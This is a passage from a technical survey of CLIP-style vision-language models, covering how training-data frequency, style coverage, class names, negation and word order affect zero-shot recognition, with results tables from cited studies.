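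A rare concept with 30 pairs needs 10^(10/6.2), or about 41, times as many to gain ten points, which is roughly 1,200 pairs. The next ten points would take about 50,000 pairs, if the trend continued. Searching for pictures of this one concept might easily provide the first 1,200, but enlarging the whole collection with the same mix of concepts would require 41 × 400 million, or about 16 billion, pairs.

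Larger web collections tend to keep the same mix of concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts they studied were extremely rare relative to the size of each collection. Concept counts were also correlated across collections, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

The calculation assumes that adding pictures of one concept has the same effect as moving from a rare concept to a common one. The study compares different concepts but does not track any single concept as its examples increase. Many of the rare concepts are bird species and aircraft models, which may be hard to tell apart however many pictures a model is trained on.

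The table also contains evidence that a concept's own count only partly explains accuracy. For concepts with one to ten pairs, accuracy is 12% after training on CC-3M, 26% after CC-12M and 52% after LAION-400M. The models had about the same number of counted examples of each concept, so the extra accuracy must come from the rest of the data or from examples that the count missed. The row covers different concepts in each column, but the comparison probably understates the gain, because anything that appears ten times in 400 million pairs is very obscure, while an ordinary object might appear only ten times in three million.

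### Two controls and a test of rare concepts

A common concept is also likely to have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this resemblance, rather than the number of examples itself, could explain why accuracy is higher for common concepts. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a version of LAION with 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million whose images were most similar to the test sets, and examined a model trained on the remainder. Its accuracy was much lower, but still rose with the logarithm of the number of examples. They found the same trend in a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

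They also built a test of rare concepts called "Let It Wag!". It has 130,000 images of 290 concepts that are among the least frequent in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of the concepts have fewer than 100 matched pairs. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet:

| Training data | Image encoder | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|---|
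| CC-12M | ViT-B-16 | 37.4% | 11.5% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-16 | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| OpenAI's private pairs | ViT-L-14 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| DataComp-DFN (web pairs filtered for quality) | ViT-H-14 | 83.4% | 71.9% |

Choosing among 290 names should be easier than among ImageNet's 1,000, so the drop is larger than it looks. But rarity may not explain the whole drop, because many of the 290 concepts are similar to one another, such as different finches, warblers, snakes and versions of the same airliner. The strongest model in the table lost only 11.5 points. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so better models are narrowing the gap.

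### Why a count of zero need not mean absence

Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with a count of zero out of their main graphs because their counting method misses some examples. The caption search misses a bird that is named only in Latin. The tagging model also misses some pictures, especially at the strict 0.7 cut-off, which the researchers chose to avoid false matches.

The count for the red-necked grebe in LAION-400M is zero. This water bird is widespread and often photographed, so it is hard to believe that 400 million web images include no picture of it. The accuracy figures also suggest that the count missed examples. The LAION-400M model is almost as accurate on concepts with a count of zero (51.8%) as on those with one to ten pairs (52.1%). For the three smaller collections, accuracy on zero-count concepts is clearly lower, so more of those concepts may really be missing.

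A concept can appear in the training images or other signals even if the text never names it, so a correct count of zero mentions doesn't show that the concept was absent. CC-3M's captions had proper names removed, so a photograph of a Boeing 707 could have stayed in the data with a caption that mentions only an airliner. Obstructive apnoea was probably also present but unnamed in SleepLM's training data.

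Removing examples on purpose gives a cleaner test. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) describes training on captioned ImageNet photographs after cutting the rarest classes to one image each, or to none. CLIP generalised better to these classes when it used a frozen text encoder already trained on other data. An ordinary classifier got this benefit only when it used CLIP's text embeddings of the class names as fixed weights and also trained on a changing sample of those names. Otherwise, every name is a possible answer at every step, and the loss keeps pushing all the training images away from the names that have no images.

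### Does CLIP succeed because it has seen near-copies?

CLIP is unusually good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings, where classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly. This may be because CLIP's web training data contains the test sketches or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet's classes.

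Similarity here means the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings in an existing CLIP model. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP was more accurate on sketches with closer matches in LAION-400M. It was right on 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and on up to 69% of those with a near-exact copy.

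To measure how much this mattered, they found the ImageNet training photograph most similar to each test sketch, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

A CLIP model trained on the remainder identified 44.8% of the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on photographs would identify about 14%. Close matches therefore explain about five percentage points of CLIP's advantage, but not the other 30 or so. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of objects, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

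But deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and horses in the data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers trained a classifier to separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They used it to estimate that at least 11 million renditions remained in a version of the earlier study's data from which they had removed close matches to six test sets.

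They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as photographs with high confidence, and compared it with models trained on the same number of other images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

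When CLIP was trained on photographs without renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, although it could still recognise objects in other photographs. CLIP therefore needs training images in styles similar to the test sketches, though not near-copies of them. Training on photographs still reduced the number of renditions needed. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions, models that had started with more photographs reached the same accuracy with far fewer renditions.

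### Controlling which styles and classes appear together

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, tests, for example, whether a model that has seen photographs of dogs, photographs of cats and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. They trained CLIP models on photographs and five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings. In each experiment they held back some classes in one style and tested the model on those pictures. The training data always included photographs of those classes paired with their names, so only the combination of class and style was new.

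| Training data, in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the held-back sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not on the answer list | 27.1% |
| All other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All other styles, and sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| All other styles, and sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
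| All other styles, and sketches of every class, including those in the test | 44.3% |

Training on several styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, even when none of them were sketches. Adding suitable sketches brought accuracy to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training that included sketches of the test classes. Overall results were similar with two other collections of photographs, other image encoders and SigLIP's loss.

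Sketches of other classes did not help when those classes were also possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Using sketches of classes that were not possible answers removed this shortcut and added eight or nine points. DeViSE's bias towards its training classes is a similar problem. A model that has learned to connect a kind of signal with a few familiar names may give those names to every new signal of that kind.

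The model identified only 1.7% of quick line drawings of classes it had not seen in that style, even though it had trained on photographs of those classes and pictures of them in four other styles. For classes it had seen as line drawings, it identified 50.7%. Captions that named the style, such as "a quickdraw of a dog", might have taught the model to keep line drawings apart from other pictures. Removing the style from every caption moved the embeddings of line drawings closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the classes it had not seen as line drawings was still only 0.7%.

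Researchers examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features. They then compared each class's most important features across styles. Training on many styles increased the overlap in these features by about seven percentage points for clip art and three to four for sketches, the styles where transfer had improved.

Removing style from the captions brought the final embeddings of different styles closer together, but the network still processed line drawings with partly different groups of neurons. The embeddings could therefore look close together in a plot even when transfer has failed. The evidence that separate processing causes this failure is only correlational, because the researchers did not force the network to share neurons across styles and check whether accuracy improved.

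Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same process may explain CLIP's 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, although they note that other factors could have contributed. The training data no longer included the sketches most similar to the test images, but it still had photographs of the test classes, sketches of other things and many other styles, much like the 36.9% condition in their experiment.

### Putting familiar parts together in new ways

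Three studies from 2025 and one from 2026 test how freely models can combine things they have learned separately. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the counting study, followed it up in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). They searched two standard sets of captioned photographs for groups of objects that had never all appeared together in a model's training data, though each object had appeared separately.

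Given a caption, CLIP ranked the matching photograph in its top ten about as often for new groups of objects as for familiar ones. Its success rose with the geometric mean of the number of training examples of each object. For one object with 100,000 examples and another with 10, that mean is √(100,000 × 10) = 1,000, so a single rare object lowers the expected result considerably. However, a new group of three or more objects may contain familiar pairs, and CLIP may need to recognise only one unusual object to rank the right photograph in the top ten.

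Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters even when both parts are common. They measured each pair of words by its pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [ P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ].

If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they actually occur together in 0.001%, the actual rate divided by the chance rate is 0.1, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of that fraction, is negative.

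One study tested how well CLIP could name an ImageNet object in 200,000 generated images, each showing the object with something else. It scored each pair by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two concepts appear together in the training data than they would by chance. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was 14.8 points in the smallest of four models and 13.4 in the largest. Pasting a small picture of an object that rarely appears with the main one into real photographs also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs reduced that gap to one point but hardly changed the results on the generated images.

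These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues, because a model can succeed on a new combination and still do better on a familiar one.

Simple images allow stricter control over the training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers, without text, to name two properties such as colour and shape. They withheld some combinations from training. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on new combinations even with four times as many images. Training on more than three-quarters of the possible combinations raised accuracy on the rest above 90% for most datasets.

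At that point the embeddings had become nearly additive: the embedding of a red square was close to a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". If embeddings are additive, a model can work out a missing combination from three others. For the earlier example,

sketch of dog = photo of dog + sketch of cat − photo of cat.

Uselis and colleagues proved that if embeddings are perfectly additive and the property vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the other combinations. CLIP's image embeddings were only partly additive, and they worked well for colour but less well for some shapes and orientations.

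The newest of these tests uses video from cameras that people wore while cooking. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, counted the verbs, nouns and verb–noun pairs in the captions used to train a video–text model. They gave the model descriptions of actions and had it rank videos by how well they matched. Mean average precision was 24.3 for pairs that had appeared in training, 14.9 for new pairs of familiar words, and 15.0 when the verb or noun was new. Training on both words separately gave no visible advantage over training without one of them. New pairs may also be rarer in the test videos, which would lower average precision regardless of training.

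Among familiar verb-object pairs, the model did better on more frequent ones, even after Guo and Wray controlled for the frequency of each word. The benefit was mostly in recognising objects. With more frequent pairs, the model was better at choosing the right object ("cut onion" over "cut tomato") but slightly worse at choosing the right verb ("cut onion" over "wash onion").

Familiarity alone can raise a score. In one experiment, a small added network adjusted each caption's score according to how often its words had appeared in training. This raised average precision from 33.9 to 35.0 on familiar pairs and reduced it from 26.1 to 24.5 on new ones, while the model's ability to tell similar actions apart stayed the same. The overall score rose because most test queries used familiar pairs.

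### Recall of rare examples, or composition from related concepts

When a model answers correctly about an unlabelled concept, it may be recalling a few training examples that included the concept's name, or it may be combining related concepts. Each explanation fits some results better than others.

| Result | Recall | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with the logarithm of a concept's count | Explains it directly | Possible, if rare concepts also have poorly learned parts |
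| Equally rare concepts do better in a larger collection | Only if the count missed many examples | Explains it |
| CLIP recognises sketches after the closest matches are gone | Explains little | Explains it, since other sketches remained |
| CLIP trained only on photographs does badly on renditions | Explains it | Explains it, since the style was missing |
| Line drawings fail for classes never seen in that style | Explains it | Only if the network kept the drawings separate |
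| Familiar pairs of words do better than new pairs | Explains it | Only if the parts combine imperfectly |

When a model recognises a concept that web captions or hospital reports may mention, the better first guess is that it is recalling the concept from training. This fits the winning chest X-ray model of 2026 and much of BioCLIP 2's score on rare species, since most of the names were very probably in both models' training data. With everyday web images, concepts that appear more often in training are easier to recognise. If X-rays follow a similar trend, a finding in 2,000 reports should be noticeably easier to recognise than one in 20, and an average over several findings would hide the difference. However, the slope could be quite different for X-rays, heart traces or sleep recordings.

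Recall cannot explain the results of the flickering-light experiment, because the training data did not include the tested frequencies. Some form of transfer must also explain SleepLM's result on obstructive apnoea, because no caption contained that name.

Composition depends on having enough training examples of each part, in enough different combinations, for the encoder to represent the parts separately. Captions that mention central apnoea only when both airflow and chest movement have stopped do little to help a model learn to represent the two separately. Recordings in which one stops without the other could teach the difference, if the captions describe both airflow and chest movement.

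## How neighbouring concepts get confused

A model can learn the parts of a concept well and still label its signals as a neighbouring concept. Many of CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet are near misses. In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), CLIP's first answer was right for 64.2% of the photographs, and the right name was among its first five answers for 89.4%. So in about 70% of its errors, the right name ranked second to fifth out of 1,000.

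### Siblings with almost the same anchor

When two text anchors lie close together, their scores for any signal are also close, and a small disturbance can reverse their ranking. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) found that the similarity scores of correct image–name pairs overlap heavily with those of wrong pairs. Names from the same list of related classes were more similar to one another, with smaller margins between them.

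These errors are unevenly spread across classes. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measured CLIP's accuracy separately for each ImageNet class. With plain class names, overall accuracy was 64.1%, but the model misclassified every photograph in ten classes. The worst 100 classes averaged 14.7%, so the other 900 averaged about 70%. A larger CLIP model reached 71.6% overall but only 0.6% on its ten worst classes.

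Better prompt wording can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on the classes the model recognises worst. Averaging many templates instead of using only "A photo of a {label}" raised overall accuracy from 66.8% to 68.2%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 3.2% to 1.2%.

To find such classes, Shao and colleagues defined a matching margin. For class i it is

margin(i) = H_ii − max H_ij, taken over all other classes j,

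where H_ij is the average similarity between images of class i and the name of class j. Suppose photographs of screws average 0.27 with "screw" and 0.28 with "metal nail". The margin is −0.01, so a typical screw gets the wrong name. Across more than 200 templates and eight datasets, templates that gave the weakest classes larger margins also tended to give them higher accuracy.

CLIP can confuse neighbouring concepts even when it has only two names to choose from. *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification* (2024) tested it on pairs of ImageNet classes that it often confused, offering only the two names in each pair. CLIP identified every agaric correctly but only 10% of the mushrooms, a balanced accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing. It did much better on another pair, identifying 100% of frilled lizards and 78% of agamas.

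The mushroom result is one-sided, as you would expect if the "agaric" anchor scored slightly higher on nearly every picture of a fungus. But agarics are mushrooms with gills under the cap, so some photographs labelled "mushroom" may show agarics, in which case part of the error would come from ImageNet's labels.

### A high AUROC can hide the confusion

Pneumonia and atelectasis can both make part of a lung look white on an X-ray, so a model may give them similar scores. Suppose a hospital tests a model's "pneumonia" score on 100 X-rays showing pneumonia, 100 showing atelectasis and 800 showing healthy lungs. The overall AUROC is an average over the groups of negatives:

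AUROC = Σ_g (share of the negatives in group g) × (AUROC against group g).

Here are two invented models that separate pneumonia from healthy lungs equally well:

| Compared with | X-rays | Model that scores both diseases alike | Model that usually scores atelectasis higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | 800 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Atelectasis | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All negatives | 900 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

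Neither model can help decide which of the two diseases a patient has, although both score well overall and would score extremely well in a test against healthy lungs alone. If the first model's cut-off is set to catch 90 of the 100 pneumonias, the model will also flag about 90 of the 100 X-rays with atelectasis.

The same arithmetic applies to the AUROCs for detailed heart diagnoses. The zero-shot test in the 2026 chest X-ray contest was stricter in this respect because it included no normal X-rays.

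A researcher can avoid the problem by making the model choose between the two diagnoses. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) includes such a question in its tests of medical models, with the answers "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". But these answers overlap, because an opacity is any area that looks unusually white, and atelectasis often causes one. For a clean test, exactly one of the two names must apply to each image.

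### Familiar names attract unfamiliar signals

In ordinary use, a model has to distinguish new concepts from those it was trained on, but many tests include only the new ones. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, argued for generalised zero-shot testing, in which images can come from seen or unseen classes and the model chooses among the names of both. According to *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020), Socher and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013, but it attracted little attention until Chao and colleagues' work.

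They tested several older methods that describe each class by a list of attributes. The animal dataset had 40 seen and 10 unseen classes, and the bird dataset 150 and 50. These are the results for the method that did best on unseen classes in the easier test:

| Images from | Possible answers | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | Unseen classes only | 73.4% | 54.4% |
| Unseen classes | All classes | 0.4% | 13.2% |
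| Seen classes | Seen classes only | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Seen classes | All classes | 81.0% | 72.0% |

The added difficulty of choosing from a longer list of answers explains little of this drop. Adding the unseen names lowered accuracy on the seen classes by at most one percentage point, whereas adding the seen names almost eliminated recognition of the unseen animals.

Chao and colleagues attribute the bias to the absence of unseen classes' images from training. Training raises each seen class's score on its own images and lowers it on images of other seen classes, but nothing lowers it on images of unseen classes. If "leopard" is a seen class and "jaguar" is not, training has never penalised the model for calling a jaguar a leopard.

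Contrastive training also leaves concepts that are absent from the training data open to confusion with their neighbours. A concept whose signals appear in the data without its name is partly protected, provided that the captions for those signals don't use a neighbour's name.

The pull also appears in newer models, including the CLIP-style models that Kempf and colleagues tested on sketches. The tests on flickering lights, rare species, smartwatch activities and Wi-Fi all offered only the held-out classes as answers, as in the first row of the table. Their scores would probably fall if the familiar classes were added, but how far is hard to predict because Chao and colleagues' methods had much less training data and no text encoder.

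Subtracting a constant from every seen class's score recovers some of the lost accuracy on unseen classes but lowers accuracy on seen ones. The next section covers this correction.

### Names that mislead

The text encoder places a concept using its name, and many names are poor guides to what the signal looks like. The clearest failure occurs when one word has two meanings. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a machine and a bird. If the user supplies only the name, both get the same text embedding, so their scores are tied for every image. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) reports 0% accuracy on the machine and 46% on the bird, as expected if the program always breaks the tie in favour of the bird. Describing the intended meaning raised accuracy to 76% for the machine and 78% for the bird.

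The same thing happens with "cairn", which is both a stone memorial and a breed of dog. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) compared classes that use the main meaning of their name with classes that use a secondary one, and confirmed that multiple meanings affect accuracy. Adding a word often fixes such a name. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) suggests changing "bass" to "bass fish" and "Bombay" to "Bombay cat".

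Other names are clear to a person but put their class at a disadvantage against its neighbours. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* gives three examples from ImageNet:

- "Tusker" does not contain the word "elephant", so pictures of tuskers may score higher on "Asian elephant".
- "Balloon" is too general. CLIP misclassified most pictures in this class, and more specific names such as "hot-air balloon" often correct such errors.
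- "Screw" is a bare noun competing with "metal nail", which has an adjective. CLIP labelled pictures of screws as metal nails.

When a model confuses neighbouring concepts, it may choose the wrong name because that name's wording is closer to the captions that usually accompany such pictures. The name of the similar class therefore matters as much as the name of the right class, and a user who improves only one of them can create a new error.

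Models can also confuse a compound noun with the things its parts name. Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* with 400 such nouns, including "cricket bat" and "earring". For each noun, the model had to choose between a picture of the thing itself and pictures of what the two parts name, such as an ear and a ring. CLIP chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 33% for guessing. When it had to choose among all the images in the collection, its accuracy fell to 12%.

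CLIP made the fewest mistakes on compounds like "cricket bat", which look like neither of their parts, and the most on compounds like "earring", where one word modifies the look of the other. Kumar and colleagues report these mistakes as counts, and half of all the compounds are in the "earring" group, so the difference in error rates is smaller than the difference in counts. Still, CLIP seems to do well on familiar compounds with a look of their own because it has learned them whole. It hasn't learned unfamiliar medical terms this way, so the encoder has to work from their parts.

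Two terms can also be similar in language but have different signals, which may be why Wen and colleagues' method failed on Chinese words.

### When the embedding lacks the difference

No choice of words can separate two siblings if their signals have the same embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of siblings A and B follow exactly the same distribution. Any rule based on those embeddings gives the answer "A" to some share r of the signals, and r must be the same for both. The rule is then right on a share r of the As and a share 1 − r of the Bs, so its balanced accuracy is

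[r + (1 − r)] / 2 = 0.5.

Sometimes a model confuses two concepts because the encoder's input does not contain the difference between them. For example, a recording with only an airflow channel is not enough to reliably distinguish obstructive from central apnoea, and shrinking an X-ray may erase the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. In other cases the input contains the difference but the encoder discards it.

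*Few-shot target-driven instance detection based on open-vocabulary object detection models* (2024) reports a probable example of this problem. Its confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, shows that the model almost always predicted "hand soap" for a bottle of hand sanitiser that looks extremely similar to the soap. CLIP's image embeddings in this dataset had a silhouette score of about 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a value near 0 means that images are about as close to another class as to their own.

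Overlap of this kind is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the embedding misses the difference between two classes. They can be mixed in most of its hundreds of dimensions and still separate cleanly along one. A better check is to train a linear classifier on the same embeddings with labelled examples. BioCLIP 2's embeddings of plankton, for instance, held much more information than could be recovered using the names. By contrast, even a network trained on the labels was often wrong on the EEG question about epilepsy drugs, so better wording could hardly have helped.

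Systems that first find an object and then name it can also make errors in the finding step. *Is CLIP the main roadblock for fine-grained open-world perception?* (2024) separates the two sources of error by comparing a detector built on CLIP with CLIP itself, which is given each object already cut out of the picture. Only the detector has to find the object, so the difference between their results estimates how much error finding it adds. A similar comparison would suit sleep recordings, where a model may miss an apnoea because it falls across two 30-second segments.

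### "No dog" lands close to "dog"

A phrase and its negation have opposite meanings but share nearly all their words. Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a set of about 79,000 test examples, to measure how well models tell them apart. In its multiple-choice part, the model picks the one true sentence out of four.

On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true sentence said what the picture contained, but only 3% of the time when it said what was missing. Guessing gives 25%, so the model was systematically choosing wrong answers. A made-up question about a photograph of a dog, with no cat, shows how this can happen:

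| Sentence | True? | What is left if "not" has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| This image does not include a cat | Yes | Cat |
| This image does not include a dog | No | Dog |
| This image includes a cat | No | Cat |
| This image includes a cat but not a dog | No | Cat, dog |

A sentence that denies something plainly visible in a picture is false, but it can still be the best match for the picture if the model ignores the word "not". Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose such sentences.

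Their plots of the text embeddings support this account. In CLIP, phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog" overlapped. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, separated affirmative phrases from negated ones but placed all the negated ones close to a single point, so it barely distinguished "no dog" from "no cat". An encoder trained only on text separated the same phrases by object in one direction and by negation in another. A single text vector can therefore represent both the object and the negation, although this encoder did not also have to match images.

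CLIP-style image encoders with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters did about equally badly on negation, and newer models such as SigLIP were no better. *NegVQA* (2025), which tested 20 vision–language models, also found that they performed poorly on negation. Performance in that test first fell and then rose as models grew, so the largest models may behave differently from the small ones.

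For the medical test, Alhamoud and colleagues first paired the caption "This image shows Lung Opacity" with "This image shows Atelectasis", then with "This image does not show Lung Opacity". With the second pair, accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP, a general biomedical model, and by 33.2% for CONCH. BioMedCLIP's result is more informative because CONCH is designed for microscope images of tissue, not X-rays. Kim and Lee found the same weakness in chest X-ray models.

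Web captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on ordinary captions, its score on one set of questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. Training on the same pictures, with true negations added to the captions, raised it to 47.3%, which suggests that much of CLIP's difficulty with negation comes from the shortage of such captions.

### The same words in a different order

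"The airflow stops while the chest keeps moving" describes an obstructive apnoea. Swapping "airflow" and "chest" changes what the sentence describes but uses the same words, so a model that reduces a caption to an unordered set of words (a "bag of words") cannot distinguish the two versions.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this with a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. It has more than 50,000 cases of three kinds:

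- Attribution: "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door".
- Relation: "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse".
- Order: the original caption or one of four versions with the words shuffled.

CLIP scored 62% on attribution, where chance is 50%, and most of the four models scored near or below chance on relations. BLIP scored 88% on attribution but assigned an 81% probability to the grass eating the horse.

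Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why models that match pictures with captions so well fail at this. They shuffled the words in every caption of two standard collections and repeated the usual matching test. Most models lost little accuracy. Few collections contain two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse", so the words alone nearly always identify the right picture. Contrastive training is the same matching task on a larger scale, so it gives a model little reason to learn word order.

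*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives more recent scores for CLIP, NegCLIP and LABCLIP. NegCLIP is CLIP after further training on captions with swapped words. LABCLIP leaves CLIP unchanged and adds one linear map trained with such captions.

| Model | Attribution | Relation | Order, Flickr captions | Order, COCO captions |
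|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| CLIP | 63% | 63% | 60% | 48% |
| LABCLIP | 69% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 81% | 91% | 86% |

The high scores on order are weaker evidence than they look. The shuffled captions are ungrammatical, so a program could reject them without looking at the picture (Lo, 2026, *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*). The training captions for NegCLIP and LABCLIP also resembled some of the test's wrong answers. The attribution test is harder to pass through such shortcuts, and gains on it were only six to eight points. Newer training methods have not solved attribution either. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured SigLIP at 48.4% on it, slightly below guessing.

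CLIP has some sensitivity to word order. When Kumar and colleagues reversed the compound nouns, turning "lab coat" into "coat lab", accuracy fell from 78% to 41%. If CLIP's text vector were only a bag of words, the reversal would not have affected accuracy.

### Is one vector per sentence enough?

Kang and colleagues argue that these failures are unavoidable. They claim to prove that no space of length-one vectors compared by cosine similarity can correctly represent basic image content and also represent any one of these: which property belongs to which object, where objects are, and negation. They assume ideal encoders, which can place every image and text wherever is best, so if they are right, more data and training cannot help.

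Their argument about properties starts with a picture of two objects, x and y. Its embedding should be similar to the embeddings of x and y and dissimilar to those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues turn this into a sum to maximise. If the embeddings of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best position is

i(x, y) = [i(x) + i(y)] / |i(x) + i(y)|.

Next, they argue that giving an object a property moves its embedding slightly towards the text embedding of that property. For an object x with property a,

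i(x with a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a),

where δ is small and p is the same for any object equally similar to the property. Adding a red car and a blue dog then gives, apart from rescaling,

(1 − δ) [i(car) + i(dog)] + p t(red) + q t(blue).

A picture of a blue car and a red dog gives the same four terms as a picture of a red car and a blue dog. The two pictures therefore have identical embeddings, and no caption can match one better than the other.

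The conclusion follows if one accepts both steps, but each assumes more than the task requires. The original requirement was only that objects in the picture score higher than objects outside it. The exact sum of two vectors satisfies this, and so do many other positions. Let m be the direction halfway between "car" and "dog", and let b be a direction at right angles to every object. Place the pictures and their captions as follows:

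red car and blue dog = 0.8m + 0.6b

blue car and red dog = 0.8m − 0.6b.

Each picture scores 1 on its own caption and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 on the other picture's caption. If "car" and "dog" are at right angles, each word still scores 0.57 on both pictures, while an absent object scores 0. The direction b records which colour goes with which object, and the requirement about objects allows this.

Using a reformulated set of conditions, Lo proves that in a space with N dimensions, present objects can rank above absent ones, and every correct caption above every wrong one, for scenes of up to N/2 objects. CLIP's smaller models have 512 dimensions, enough for 256 objects. The proof guarantees only that the right caption scores higher, possibly by a tiny margin. It covers properties and objects but not Kang and colleagues' conditions on position and negation.

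Kang and colleagues' argument about negation depends on what they count as ideal. They derive that "not x" must point exactly opposite to "x", which makes two negated phrases as similar as the originals, since (−x) · (−y) = x · y. But they also require "not a dog" and "not a cat" to be more similar than "dog" and "cat", because both negated phrases are true of almost everything else. This requirement contradicts the equality. To tell whether a picture shows a dog, a classifier only has to score dog pictures higher on "dog" than on "no dog", and other pictures higher on "no dog", so it does not need to meet all of these conditions.

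Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Using computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes, they trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its colour from the embedding of the whole scene. With eight possible colours, these classifiers were right 96% of the time on images and 100% on captions. However, CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time.

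The 96% somewhat overstates what the embeddings hold. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to list the colours in a scene while ignoring which object had which, and classifiers on those embeddings still scored 66% on images and 85% on text. Their other experiment is more convincing. They multiplied CLIP's text embeddings by a single learned matrix, without changing either encoder, and accuracy at choosing between captions rose from 58% to 95%. This could not have happened if the two pictures had the same embedding. Both encoders had recorded which colour belonged to which shape, but in different directions of the shared space, so cosine similarity did not reflect it.

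The same method helped much less on real photographs, as the attribution scores show, and crowded scenes may be a further obstacle. The image classifiers' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to pooling all regions of an image into one vector, which they say completely destroys the link between nouns and adjectives. That claim is too strong for images of two simple shapes, but pooling may well lose some of the links in a crowded scene.

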